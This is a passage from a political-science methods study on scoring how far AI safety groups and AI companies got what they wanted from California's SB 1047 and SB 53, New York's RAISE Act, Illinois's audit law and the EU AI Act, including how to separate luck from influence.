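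Under SB 53, Anthropic attained four of the six major requests on its July 2024 list and partly attained a fifth, for a score of 75 per cent, up from 50 per cent under SB 1047. SB 53 has no Frontier Model Division, pricing rules or customer checks, and it mostly limits fines to matters that Anthropic had considered acceptable. Its whistleblower protections are narrower than SB 1047's but broader than Anthropic had asked for.

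SB 53 does not meet the request for liability after a catastrophe, which the July letter called the core of Anthropic's proposal. If that request carries 50 of 100 points and the other five carry 10 each, SB 53 scores 45 per cent and SB 1047 scores 70 per cent, which reverses the order of the two bills.

Equal weights seem closer to the company's view in 2025. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised its disclosure requirements over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, which it had never fully endorsed. But its priorities may have changed between the two bills. A study of SB 53 should base Anthropic's main position on what it said in 2025 and use the older list only to show how much the two bills differ.

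### When a group is scored against its own text

The 43 per cent above is the score for a list of duties, and it cannot easily be assigned to particular groups. In June 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked for "a clear and sensible governance framework", and Encode Justice welcomed "essential safeguards". The committee's excerpts from their letters contain no position on who should audit a developer or how quickly it should report an incident. The groups had little reason to list such demands, because the bill they were co-sponsoring already contained them.

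Even the first version of a bill is a compromise. Sponsors and the author drop some ideas because the author dislikes them, and others because they expect a committee to reject them. Coding the sponsor's position from the bill leaves out those concessions. If the legislature then passes the text unchanged, the sponsor's distance is zero and its tally is 100 per cent, however much it gave up beforehand.

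The choice of document changes the score for SB 53 by 57 points, an unusually large difference. The bill's co-sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. They attained 100 per cent of their position if it is defined by their support for the final bill, but only 43 per cent if it is defined by the duties in SB 1047. The higher score is a poor measure of success, because this way of scoring rewards groups for abandoning demands before drafting. The lower score could understate the success of the Secure AI Project, which did not co-sponsor SB 1047 and may never have wanted all of its provisions.

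The bias can also run the other way, because a legislature can improve on a sponsor's draft and earn the sponsor nothing. Put no audits at 0, audits "as appropriate" at 50 and compulsory yearly audits at 100. If the sponsors' position is the introduced text of SB 1047, the passed bill would have given them

|50 − 0| − |50 − 100| = 50 − 50 = 0

If the sponsors wanted compulsory audits from the start but left them out because they expected resistance, the correct gain is 100. The June analysis attributes the change to the committee's amendments, and the introduced text cannot show whether the sponsors welcomed those amendments.

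The same problem arises when a company succeeds in amending a bill. As Anthropic had proposed, the passed text of SB 1047 made the quality of a developer's safety plan relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. A researcher who uses the amended text as the starting point will not count that change as a gain for Anthropic. Excluding only the official co-sponsors would therefore not solve the problem.

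A better rule is to take a sponsor's position from documents it published before drafting began, such as a policy platform or a consultation response. SB 294 helps a little, since it shows that testing, disclosure and liability were on the agenda before SB 1047, but it is Wiener's document and cannot stand in for the views of three separate organisations. Where no earlier document exists, the researcher can ask the group for its drafting notes and treat the answers with caution, because groups have reasons to remember their original aims as bolder or more modest than they were. If that fails, the researcher should mark the cell "inferred from the bill" and report the study's averages with and without such cells.

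Tracking "the sponsors" as one actor across the two bills also makes little sense, because the sponsors changed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored only SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored only SB 53. Encode is the only AI safety group that co-sponsored both. The economic security group also co-sponsored both, but it falls outside the definition of an AI safety group used here.

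### How one coding error spreads

Researchers often take positions from a published table to save time. Chun and colleagues list a sample of supporters and opponents of SB 1047 in an appendix. Of the four leading AI companies in the sample, they mark OpenAI and Anthropic "Pro" and Google and Meta "Con".

The OpenAI entry is wrong. On 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter whose subject line ended with "OPPOSE". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California’s AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) reported the company's opposition the same day. Chun and colleagues' article came later, since it also covers the September veto.

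We can show how the mistake affects a score by assigning 0 to having no law and 100 to the passed bill, and accepting the table's other three entries for now.

| Measure after the veto | OpenAI as listed | OpenAI corrected | Mean of four companies as listed | Mean corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 100 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Gain from no law | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from the passed bill | −100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

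One wrong word in OpenAI's recorded position changes its distance score from that of a complete winner to that of a complete loser. Its gain measured from the passed bill is off by 200 points, and the four companies together appear to have gained nothing from the veto when they in fact gained. The ordinary gain score is unaffected because a veto sets everyone's gain to zero. A researcher who published only that score would not notice the mistake, and it would carry over to any study of SB 53 that reused the same positions.

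The error also affects a conclusion about politics. The table's caption describes the split over SB 1047 as one that "does not follow traditional dividing lines", and the article describes large corporations as roughly divided. That description fits a count of two companies on each side. With OpenAI's position corrected, three of the four opposed the bill, and the fourth, Anthropic, did not fully endorse it in its second letter. On this evidence, the leading developers look much more like an industry resisting regulation, with one partial exception.

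The article contains two other errors that could affect scoring. It lists the customer checks among the provisions that the legislature removed, although Section 22604 of the passed bill contains them and the article later describes computing-cluster operators' duty to assess their customers. A coder who relied on the first statement would mark another of Anthropic's requests as attained and raise its score on the six major ones from 50 to 67 per cent. The article also says that the bill passed on 3 September, which is the date of the enrolled text, five days after the final vote. A study that used that date as the cutoff for evidence could include letters that actors wrote after they knew the result.

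Having two people code each position catches this kind of error only if they work from different evidence. If one coder copies the four companies' positions from the table, and the other reads their letters and statements and disagrees only about OpenAI, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.53, low enough to prompt a recheck. If both copy the table, alpha is 1.00 and the error goes into the results unnoticed. The table's only source for the OpenAI entry is a shortened web link, with no date or quotation. The earlier rule of copying out a dated sentence for every position would have exposed the problem, because nobody could have found a sentence of support in a letter marked "OPPOSE".

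The corrected entry still does not show OpenAI's position on each of the seven issues. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter for a federal framework in place of state rules. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. If he was right, the letter shows OpenAI's position on only one issue, whether California should legislate at all, and the company's cells for audits, shutdown and whistleblowers should stay empty. Entering zeros for all seven issues because OpenAI opposed the bill would introduce seven new coding errors.

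## Scoring New York's RAISE Act when laws copy one another

Unlike SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act became law. It did so twice, with two quite different texts, and the second takes much of its wording from SB 53. A researcher therefore has to decide which text to score, and how much a law adds to the evidence when it largely copies an earlier one.

### Three texts of one act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill on 27 March 2025. This first version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), included yearly outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *New York S 6953*, lists revised versions on 3 and 9 June. On 12 June, both houses passed the second revision, which no longer included the audits or the whistleblower section.

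Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York governors can also negotiate "chapter amendments", which are changes to a bill that the legislature has already passed. On 19 December 2025, Hochul signed the June text unchanged, with a memo recording the legislature's agreement to amend it, although press accounts often describe her as signing a weakened bill. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment repeals the June text and replaces it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

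| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed in June 2025, signed that December | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, first and repeat violations | 5 and 15 per cent of training compute costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
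| Releasing dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Same ban | No ban |
| Who is covered | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Same | Mainly frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |

How the maximum fine changed depends on the size of the developer. For a developer that had spent $1 billion on training, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million in the June revision, and then to $1 million in the amendment. For one that had spent just over $100 million, the June revision raised the maximum from about $5 million to $10 million before the amendment cut it to $1 million.

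The 72-hour reporting deadline survived, but it now applies to fewer incidents, which a coder who compares only deadlines will miss. The June text required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The amended text counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

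The revenue threshold also applies to only part of the law. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report incidents and publish basic information about new models, whatever its revenue. But only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety plan or can be fined for failing to report. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue, as an example of a company that the June bill could have covered in full.

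Coding from summaries written around the signing is risky. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) combines the June spending threshold with the later fines, and lists an annual independent audit that neither version of the bill requires. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) avoids the problem by stating that it describes the agreed amendments and that the statute "as literally enacted" differs.

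### Which text counts as final?

The RAISE Act's official sponsors are all legislators, so the nearest equivalent to California's co-sponsoring groups is a safety group that campaigned for the bill, most clearly Encode. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* quotes Encode's Adam Billen praising the legislature for passing the bill, but he takes no position on fines or audits in the quote. A coder working from it has to infer Encode's positions from a version of the bill and mark them as inferred.

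The table below takes the introduced bill as Encode's position. As before, 1 means attained and ½ means partly attained.

| Inferred demand | Signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines based on training costs | ½ | ½ | $10 million and $1 million earn the same half point |
| Incident reports in 72 hours | 1 | 1 | Fewer incidents count from 2027 |
| Yearly outside audits | 0 | 0 | Plans must describe how developers use outside assessors |
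| No release at unreasonable risk | 1 | 0 | Large developers must follow their own plans |
| Coverage based on computing costs | 1 | ½ | Low-revenue developers keep some duties |
| Total out of 5 | 3½ | 2 | |

Encode scores 70 per cent on the first text and 40 per cent on the second. The second text's zero for the release ban is debatable. If a company's plan rules out releasing a model above some level of risk, the Attorney General can fine the company for breaking that plan. A generous coder could give half a point for this, which would raise the second score to 50 per cent. However, the company decides whether its plan contains such a limit.

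If the coder instead infers Encode's position from the June bill, audits drop out because that text contains none, and four demands remain. Encode then scores 100 per cent on the December text, which is identical to its inferred position, and 50 per cent on the amended one. Encode's score on the RAISE Act can therefore range from 40 to 100 per cent, depending on how the coder infers its position and which version of the law is scored.

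Going strictly by the dates can lead a study to score the wrong text. The June version, which included the release ban, was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after Hochul signed it. She signed the amendment eight days later, so on those dates the June version was in force for about a week. A study that closed during that week could report near-complete success for a law that regulators had no realistic chance to enforce.

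The earlier rule that the reversion point is the law in force on the day of the vote also needs an exception here. The June text was already law by early 2026, so applying the rule to the amendment alone would show Encode losing 100 points on the release ban. But the signature and the amendment were parts of one bargain. The New York Law Journal (2025) describes the governor as agreeing to sign bills, rather than veto them, only if lawmakers change them as she asks. The outcome to score is therefore the amended text, and the reversion point is no law.

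The sponsors' measured success also depends on which stage of the negotiation is used as the baseline. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul's opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, including its 15-day reporting deadline. Reports that her version gave developers longer to report incidents fit this proposal, not the final text. The proposal would have scored about 30 per cent on the five demands above. Measured against Encode's inferred position, the final law therefore scored 40 points higher than no law and 10 higher than the governor's proposal, but 30 lower than the bill the legislature passed.

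A group's score also depends on the date of the statement used. In *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push for Gov. Hochul* (2025), published on 15 December, Tech Oversight Project urged the governor to sign the bill "as passed by the legislature". Five days later, after the deal, it called the signature a "key victory" (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). The organisation mainly campaigns against the power of large technology companies, not for AI safety, but the same problem applies to AI safety groups. It got about half of what it asked for if coded from the first statement, and everything if coded from the second.

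The industry group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), also welcomed the alignment with California, as a step towards less "patchwork policy". Both reactions may be sincere, since Tech:NYC was comparing the result with a separate set of rules for New York and the other group was comparing it with a veto. But neither reaction is evidence of what the group wanted before the deal.

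### Two laws with one source

According to City & State's account of the negotiation, New York's legislators started from the text of California's SB 53 and bargained over changes to it. This makes the RAISE Act's dependence on SB 53 unusually easy to establish. The next table lists the main provisions of the two laws.

| Provision | SB 53 | RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
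| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | Yes |
| 24-hour emergency reports | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for other incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | No | Yes |
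| New oversight office that can make rules | No | Yes |
| Registration and fees for large developers | No | Yes |

Counting every provision that each law contains gives 8 rows for California and 10 for New York, or 18 in all. Six of New York's rows repeat decisions that California had already made. Adopting the package was still a decision, because trade groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress had asked Hochul for a veto. It deserves one row, not six. With New York's four departures from the Californian text, the count becomes

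8 + 1 + 4 = 13 decisions

The extra rows can also raise the score. Suppose a group wanted all six shared provisions and won two of the other six rows. Counting each copied provision separately gives the group a score of (6 + 6 + 2) ÷ 18, or 78 per cent. Counting the copied package as a single decision lowers the score to (6 + 1 + 2) ÷ 13, or 69 per cent.

Splitting provisions makes the inflation worse. New York's safety plan must cover ten topics, from cybersecurity to the use of outside assessors, and the list follows California's. If the researcher counts every topic as a separate issue in both laws, the 18 rows become 36 and the group's score rises to 89 per cent, even though nothing about the laws or the group has changed. A statistical test on those 36 rows would also greatly overstate certainty, because it would count 15 copied rows as independent evidence.

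The strongest new evidence from New York comes from the provisions that differ from California's SB 53. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from the bill's sponsors, names the shorter deadline, the higher fines for repeat violations and the new office as protections beyond California's. New York also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they *handle* risks, while SB 53 requires them to describe how they *approach* them. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, but the New York Law Journal said it went no further in substance than SB 53. The Journal seems to undervalue a deadline one fifth as long as California's, though New York's law is weaker on whistleblowers.

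California's SB 53 both helped and hurt the RAISE Act. In October 2025, Transformer reported that insiders thought a veto less likely because California had just enacted SB 53. But SB 53 also gave Hochul a weaker text to offer in place of the June bill. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the other main sponsor, said that some in industry had presented SB 53 as the ceiling on AI safety rules. A researcher who scores the two laws separately will miss both effects.

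The RAISE Act and SB 53 are also both related to SB 1047, California's earlier vetoed bill. As introduced, the RAISE Act closely resembled SB 1047, with yearly audits, 72-hour reports and whistleblower protection that extended to contractors and unpaid advisers. SB 53 grew out of SB 1047 too. Zhang and colleagues see an emerging global convergence on published safety frameworks, and describe jurisdictions as independently reaching similar conclusions about catastrophic risk. That could be true of China, the EU and the United States, but California and New York should not count as two independent cases. A study that includes all four laws in this comparison has closer to two cases, one European and one American, although some decisions within the American case were separate.

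The second law still matters to the groups that campaigned for it, even if it doesn't count as an independent observation. Encode lists the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as separate "recent wins", and for a campaigner they are, since each law adds a legal protection that can be enforced even if another state repeals its own.

### Audits arrive in another state

Illinois also matters because SB 315 made outside audits compulsory, a demand that had failed elsewhere. The audit requirement failed with SB 1047 and was dropped from SB 53, and New York's legislators removed it from the RAISE Act between March and June 2025. The Illinois requirement became law in July 2026 and starts in 2028.

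Encode still scores zero on audits if the researcher counts only what New York law requires. But the companies that would have needed an auditor in New York are probably much the same ones that will need one in Illinois. If the researcher asks instead whether the leading developers must undergo audits anywhere in the United States, the answer changed from no to yes in July 2026, and Encode's score on the five demands rises from 40 to 60 per cent.

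The wider question is legitimate, but a researcher who looks for each failed demand in fifty states will eventually find some of them, and will be less likely to notice the states that rejected them. The researcher should therefore fix the list of states in advance and record failures alongside successes.

California's voluntary scheme, SB 813, is harder to code. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. It does not make developers hire them either. For a group that wanted compulsory audits, SB 813 should count as "not attained". State approval of auditors should be coded as a separate issue, on which the group may have succeeded. Half a point would be reasonable only if the group had named a voluntary scheme as its fallback before the vote.

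Other states took smaller steps in 2026. The same paper reports that Connecticut began a pilot with up to five verification organisations and Virginia asked a state commission to study whether such organisations would be useful. Coding any mention of independent verification as a success would produce successes in four states, although only Illinois had imposed the duty.

### How long to wait

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047, so a study that followed the SB 1047 campaign for a year after the veto would include SB 53 only if it counted the last day. A two-year window would also include the Illinois audits, which came 22 months after the veto.

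A longer scoring window captures more delayed successes, but it also gives other causes more time to influence the law. By the time California enacted SB 813, breaches by AI agents had prompted new calls for outside checks, as *Key Institutional Considerations* notes. Some legislators may have voted for verification because of those breaches, and the 2024 campaign may have had little influence on them. The groups' demands also change over time, and federal pre-emption could remove the Illinois duty before the first audit.

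Waiting also raises the question of whether a late success should count as much as an early one. One option is to score the share of the window during which a duty binds developers:

time score = months in force ÷ months in the window

A five-year window could open in February 2024, when Wiener introduced SB 1047. If the Illinois duty applies from January 2028 and survives, it will be in force for 13 of the 60 months, which gives a time score of 22 per cent. An ordinary tally taken in August 2026 would already give full marks. The tally is better for finding out whether the demand became law, and the time score for how long developers were under the duty.

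Two dated scores would be enough for most studies. The main one should use the first version of the law that nobody has already agreed to replace, which for the RAISE Act is the March 2026 amendment. The second, two years later, should check the original demands against the laws of the preselected states and show each duty's effective date beside the score. Two years gives legislatures time to return to a rejected idea without extending the campaign indefinitely.

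For SB 1047, however, anyone who chooses a two-year window today already knows that it includes Illinois. The RAISE Act allows a fairer test because its second date falls in March 2028, so researchers can commit to that date before they know the result.

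## Telling influence from luck

A group can ask for a clause, see the clause become law and still have had nothing to do with it. In 1980 Brian Barry, whose word for this is luck, proposed a way of separating what an actor achieves from what it would have got anyway. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, set out his two components. An actor's luck is its chance of getting its way if it does nothing. Its decisiveness is how much an effort raises that chance. Adding the two gives the actor's chance of success:

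success = luck + decisiveness

Suppose a safety group wants a bill to require incident reports. If the group does nothing, the bill has a 60 per cent chance of including the requirement, because several legislators already like the idea. If the group campaigns, the chance rises to 70 per cent. Its luck is 60 per cent and its decisiveness is 10 percentage points. Over 100 such campaigns it would win about 70, and about 60 of those wins would have happened anyway, provided that campaigning never makes it lose an issue it would otherwise have won. So when the group wins, the chance that its campaign made the difference is 10 in 70, or about 14 per cent.

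A group with a harder cause can have the opposite profile:

| Invented campaign | Luck | Decisiveness | Success | Share of wins due to effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 60% | 10 points | 70% | 14% |
| Licensing | 5% | 35 points | 40% | 88% |

A tally of demands puts the incident-reporting group far ahead, although the licensing group changes the outcome three and a half times as often.

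The gain score divides in the same way. Let C be where the law would have ended up if one group had stayed at home while everyone else carried on as before. Then

luck = |x − RP| − |x − C|

influence = |x − C| − |x − O|

and the two add up to the gain. In the earlier invented example, a safety group at 80 gained 60 points when a legislature with no law on incident reports passed one at 60. If the legislature would have settled on 50 without the group, 50 points of the gain are luck and 10 are influence. If it would have passed the same law anyway, all 60 are luck. The reversion point is no substitute for C. Anyone can look up what the law is if the legislature does nothing, but what the legislature would have done without one particular group is always an estimate.

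The estimate also depends on which groups the researcher imagines removing. If two safety groups campaign for a clause and either campaign would have been enough to get it passed, removing one group changes nothing, so neither was decisive alone. Without both, the clause might have failed. For bills with several co-sponsors, such as SB 53, it therefore makes sense to estimate the influence of the whole coalition as well as that of each member.

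### Where a safety group's luck could come from

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations over the AI Act. Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a crisis or shock that suddenly draws officials' attention to a problem, and *Viral Lobbying* (Crepaz, Junk and colleagues, 2022) applies it to the Covid-19 pandemic. If ChatGPT would have led the EU to regulate general-purpose models whatever anyone said, safety groups that had asked for such rules were lucky. This explanation is limited by the fact that Slovenia had suggested treating these models separately a year before the release, and France had developed the idea during 2022. ChatGPT better explains the duties that the Parliament added in June 2023. Even there, the shock may have helped a group achieve more if it had draft wording ready when politicians started looking for it.

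Public opinion may also explain why a group gets what it wants, since polls show large majorities of Americans in favour of safety rules for AI. *The people versus the money* examined 41 EU policy issues on which the public had been polled, using 2,085 news articles and survey responses from 183 lobbyists. Groups with more economic resources were generally more influential, but only when a majority of the public shared their position. If the same is true of AI laws, popularity adds to a group's luck and also makes its lobbying more effective, so a researcher who attributes every popular demand's success to luck will miss some real influence. Groups also campaign to change public opinion, and majority support is not luck if the group helped to create it.

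Some AI companies wanted part of what safety groups wanted. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Microsoft asked for a stricter tier in the AI Act in the same month as Riesgos Catastróficos Globales did. In Barry's account, an actor gets luckier, but not more powerful, as its interests move closer to those of powerful friends. Lukes and Haglund give the example of Mexico, which would be luckier than Costa Rica, but no more powerful, if its interests coincided more closely with those of the United States. Likewise, a safety group that shares a demand with a large developer is luckier but not more powerful, unless it persuaded the developer to adopt that demand.

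Rules that require what companies already do are also easier to win. Senator Wiener's office presented SB 53 as writing the companies' voluntary commitments into law. A developer that already publishes a safety plan has little reason to fight a clause requiring one, so that clause might have passed with very little pressure. The safety groups may have helped secure the voluntary commitments, but a score that starts with the bill doesn't count that earlier influence.

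The form of a demand may also affect a group's score. If Lake is right that enforceable duties survive drafting better than broad principles, a group that asks for reports within 72 hours will outscore one that asks for caution, even if legislators pay equal attention to both.

### Influence that the score misses

The opposite error occurs when a group prevents something worse. Political scientists call it counteractive lobbying when a group lobbies to offset its opponents' efforts.

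Suppose a state already has an incident-reporting law at 60, and a safety group stands at 80. Companies campaign to weaken the law to 10. The group campaigns against them, and the legislature settles on 40. The group's gain is

|80 − 60| − |80 − 40| = 20 − 40 = −20

If the companies would have got their 10 without the group's campaign, its influence is

|80 − 10| − |80 − 40| = 70 − 40 = 30

The group had bad luck worth −50 points and recovered 30 of them. The gain score records only the loss.

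New York's RAISE Act may be a real example of safety groups having influence in a negotiation that looks like a defeat. On the demands inferred for Encode, the final law scores 30 points lower than the bill the legislature passed, but 10 points higher than Governor Hochul's opening proposal. Pressure from safety groups may have produced those 10 points, or the legislators who bargained with the governor may have won them without the groups' help.

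Groups can influence a law without any observable lobbying. Dür's example is the EU's farm policy, where the Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react before it proposes a reform. A governor's staff could likewise drop a clause because they expect a fight over it, and a researcher who counts letters and meetings would miss that influence.

### Groups that did not lobby

One way to estimate luck is to look at organisations that wanted a policy outcome but did not lobby for it. Junk and Hanegraaff (2022), in *Are active lobbyists more satisfied with policy outcomes than free riders?*, noted that lobbying research had not tested whether organisations that lobby are more satisfied than those that leave the work to others. Testing this requires a sample that includes organisations that did not lobby.

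*Structural lobbying power?* (2026) used a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the pandemic, including leaders of organisations that lobbied little or not at all. The leaders reported how far they had got what they wanted on Covid policies and on other matters. Larger organisations reported more success even when they lobbied little. On Covid policies, business groups and organisations in economically important sectors also reported more success. This is good evidence that some organisations have an advantage that does not come from lobbying, though the leaders may have misjudged how well policy served them.

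A survey by Crepaz and colleagues suggests how large such advantages can be. It was sent to almost 6,000 organisations in seven European countries and at EU level in June 2020 and again a year later. Response rates were 22.7 and 14.3 per cent, and about 1,500 different organisations took part. On a scale from 0 to 10, their statistical model estimated preference attainment in 2021 at 5.8 for organisations with at least five public-affairs staff and 4.3 for those with less than one. Business scored 5.1, and non-governmental organisations and citizen groups scored 4.4. These figures compare types of organisation rather than lobbyists with non-lobbyists, so they do not separate luck from effort.

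Scholars disagree about what to call an advantage that needs no effort. *Structural lobbying power?* treats it as a form of power. The political scientist Keith Dowding prefers "systematic luck", meaning that some groups get what they want without acting because of how society is organised. Lukes and Haglund object that a lasting match between a group's interests and public policy cannot be mere chance. They argue that businesses constrain governments simply by doing business, because a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on what businesses do. The objection is persuasive for AI developers, since a legislature that softens a bill for fear of losing investment has responded to them even if none of them lobbied. It is less persuasive for safety groups, which have no investment to withdraw, so "luck" is usually the right word when they get their way without trying.

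Comparing groups that lobbied with groups that stayed silent cannot work within a single law. Two groups with the same position on a clause get the same score, whether or not they lobbied, because the clause has only one outcome. If Encode campaigned for audits in New York and another safety group wanted them but did nothing, both score zero. The European survey avoids this problem because the organisations wanted different things. For AI laws, researchers would have to compare issues instead of groups. If safety groups won four of six provisions they lobbied for (67 per cent) and three of six they wanted but did not lobby for (50 per cent), the crude estimate of decisiveness is 17 percentage points.

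That estimate could be too high or too low. Groups tend to lobby where they expect to win, which makes lobbying look more effective than it is. They may also concentrate on the causes in most trouble, which makes it look less effective. *Party Collaboration as a Route to Advocacy Success?* surveyed 478 advocates on 50 issues in five countries and found no higher preference attainment among those who worked with political parties. Working with parties may not help, or advocates with difficult causes may be more likely to seek allies. Legislators also copy laws from other states, so a group's campaign in California can change the text of a New York law even if the group did nothing there.

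### Movement between drafts

If a group's request is dated, the researcher can compare the last draft before the request with the first one after it and check whether the text moved towards the group's position. This at least excludes provisions that were already in the draft when the group asked for them.

The AI Act codes given earlier can illustrate this. The Future of Life Institute published its five demands in July 2023, and Riesgos Catastróficos Globales sent its six that October. The Parliament's text of June 2023 is the closest earlier text with codes for both groups.

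| Demands, compared from June 2023 to the final Act | Moved closer | Unchanged | Moved away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The Act moved closer to only three of the 11 demands, and two of those changes have obvious explanations other than influence. The institute got a single definition of general-purpose AI, but the Council already favoured the broad approach the institute wanted. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales got a stricter tier, but negotiators were already discussing one when its paper appeared. The third change partly met the group's demand about what providers must do after releasing a model, by requiring them to report serious incidents. This is the best candidate for influence, but confirming it would still take evidence that a negotiator read the paper or heard the argument.

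Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 passes the test more convincingly, because its request was specific and the bill changed within weeks. On 23 July 2024, the company asked for the quality of a developer's safety plan to count in judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and the bill that passed in August included this provision. Other companies may have made the same request privately, so the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic's letter caused the change.

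Finding a group's distinctive wording in the law can strengthen the case that its campaign was decisive. In the earlier example, the chance that the group's campaign was decisive was 14 per cent, based on 10 decisive wins and 60 lucky ones. If its unusual phrasing appears in the law in 60 per cent of the decisive wins, but in only 10 per cent of the lucky ones, where drafters borrowed convenient text for a clause they were going to write anyway, then it appears in 6 wins of each kind. Finding the phrasing therefore raises the chance that the campaign was decisive to 50 per cent. The percentages are invented, but they show why even a clause that a group drafted itself may not settle whether its campaign was decisive. Influence over the wording is also a smaller achievement than influence over whether the duty exists.

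### Asking who had influence

A researcher could trust a high attainment score more if both the group and its rivals also considered the group influential. Oeri and colleagues tested how often these measures agree. In 2019, they invited 680 organisations and other stakeholders in Swiss energy policy to take a survey, and received 312 usable responses. Respondents rated their own influence on a six-point scale and listed the organisations they considered influential. To measure preference attainment, the researchers took 44 items from the government's consultations on two energy and climate bills and checked whether parliament had decided each one as the organisation wanted. This gave them 4,957 organisation-item pairs.

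Organisations got their preferred outcome in 61 per cent of those pairs, yet no respondent named more than half of the organisations as influential. Self-rated influence and reputation agreed modestly, but attainment showed no common trend with reputation and only a weak, irregular one with self-ratings. In the Swiss data, then, attainment was a very poor indicator of whether anyone thought an organisation had caused the result.

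Organisations with larger political budgets rated themselves as more influential, and others named them as influential more often. But with each step up the seven-step budget scale, the odds of attaining a preference were about 5 per cent lower. This could happen even if spending does no harm, because organisations may spend most when a bill threatens them, and a large budget would then partly be a sign that they are losing.

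As with SB 1047, many of the preferences that count as attained in the Swiss study never took effect. Voters rejected one of the study's two bills, on carbon emissions, in a 2021 referendum, and that bill supplied 18 of the 44 items.

Crepaz and colleagues found similar disagreement in the pandemic surveys when they compared organisations' perceived impact, preference attainment and satisfaction with policy. No two measures led to the same conclusions about the effects of resources, group type and how hard the pandemic had hit an organisation. The hardest-hit organisations rated their own impact higher than other organisations rated theirs, but did not report more preference attainment. In 2021 the average was 4.8 out of 10 for attainment and 3.6 for impact. On average, then, organisations reported getting more than they credited to their own efforts, which fits Barry's account, but the two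 questions differ too much for the gap to be an exact measure of luck.

AI safety groups' self-ratings, such as Encode's list of "recent wins", are easy to find but hard to trust. Animal Ask cites research in which lobbyists rated their own success higher than objective data supported. A rival's complaint that a safety group had too much influence is better evidence, though rivals exaggerate too. Agreement between the measures would strengthen a claim of influence, but they disagree often enough that a mismatch does not refute it.

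### Following the trail

Process-tracing examines the chain of events directly. Dür lists what a researcher should check: what the group wanted, how it tried to influence officials, whether it reached them, how they responded, how far the outcome reflected its wishes, and whether it said it was satisfied. For an AI safety group, the ideal trail might start with an email to a legislator's office proposing an amendment, followed by a staff memo recommending it for the reasons the group gave, and then by a new draft that contains it.

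Such trails are likely to be more complete in California than in Brussels. California's committee analyses sometimes explain why an amendment was necessary, while researchers studying the AI Act have to rely more on leaks and interviews because the talks were closed.

Interviews can also mislead, because lobbyists tend to claim influence while officials tend to deny that anyone influenced them. Dür adds that people remember events badly and fit them into a story afterwards, and that researchers often interview whoever is easiest to reach. For the EU, that usually means Commission officials, who may prefer one version of events. People interviewed now about the AI Act's December 2023 deal are recalling events from three years ago, and they know which rules survived.

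Since process-tracing tends to miss influence and preference attainment tends to overstate it, Dür recommends combining them. The EAR instrument, developed by Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren, does this systematically by combining the group's view of its own influence, the views of other key players, and the researcher's analysis of the process. For the Future of Life Institute, a researcher would start with the attainment score of 40 per cent. If tracing could document the institute's role in only one of its two half-points, a cautious researcher would report attainment of 40 per cent and documented influence of 10 per cent. The institute's actual influence could still be higher than 40 per cent, because it may also have prevented something worse.

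Combining methods takes time, which usually means studying fewer cases. Dür also asks what a researcher should do when the methods give different results, but offers no general rule. In a study of AI laws, a documented chain of events should outweigh a group's reputation for influence, because a reader can check each link. But an incomplete chain should count as "unknown" instead of "no influence".

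### Does luck average out?

In their study of 70 EU proposals, Dür and colleagues accept that luck may explain an individual success, and that bargaining between the EU institutions could in principle have produced the same laws without any lobbying. But they argue that if only luck mattered, one type of actor should not systematically succeed more than others. A statistically significant link between success and actor type therefore suggests that luck is not the only cause.

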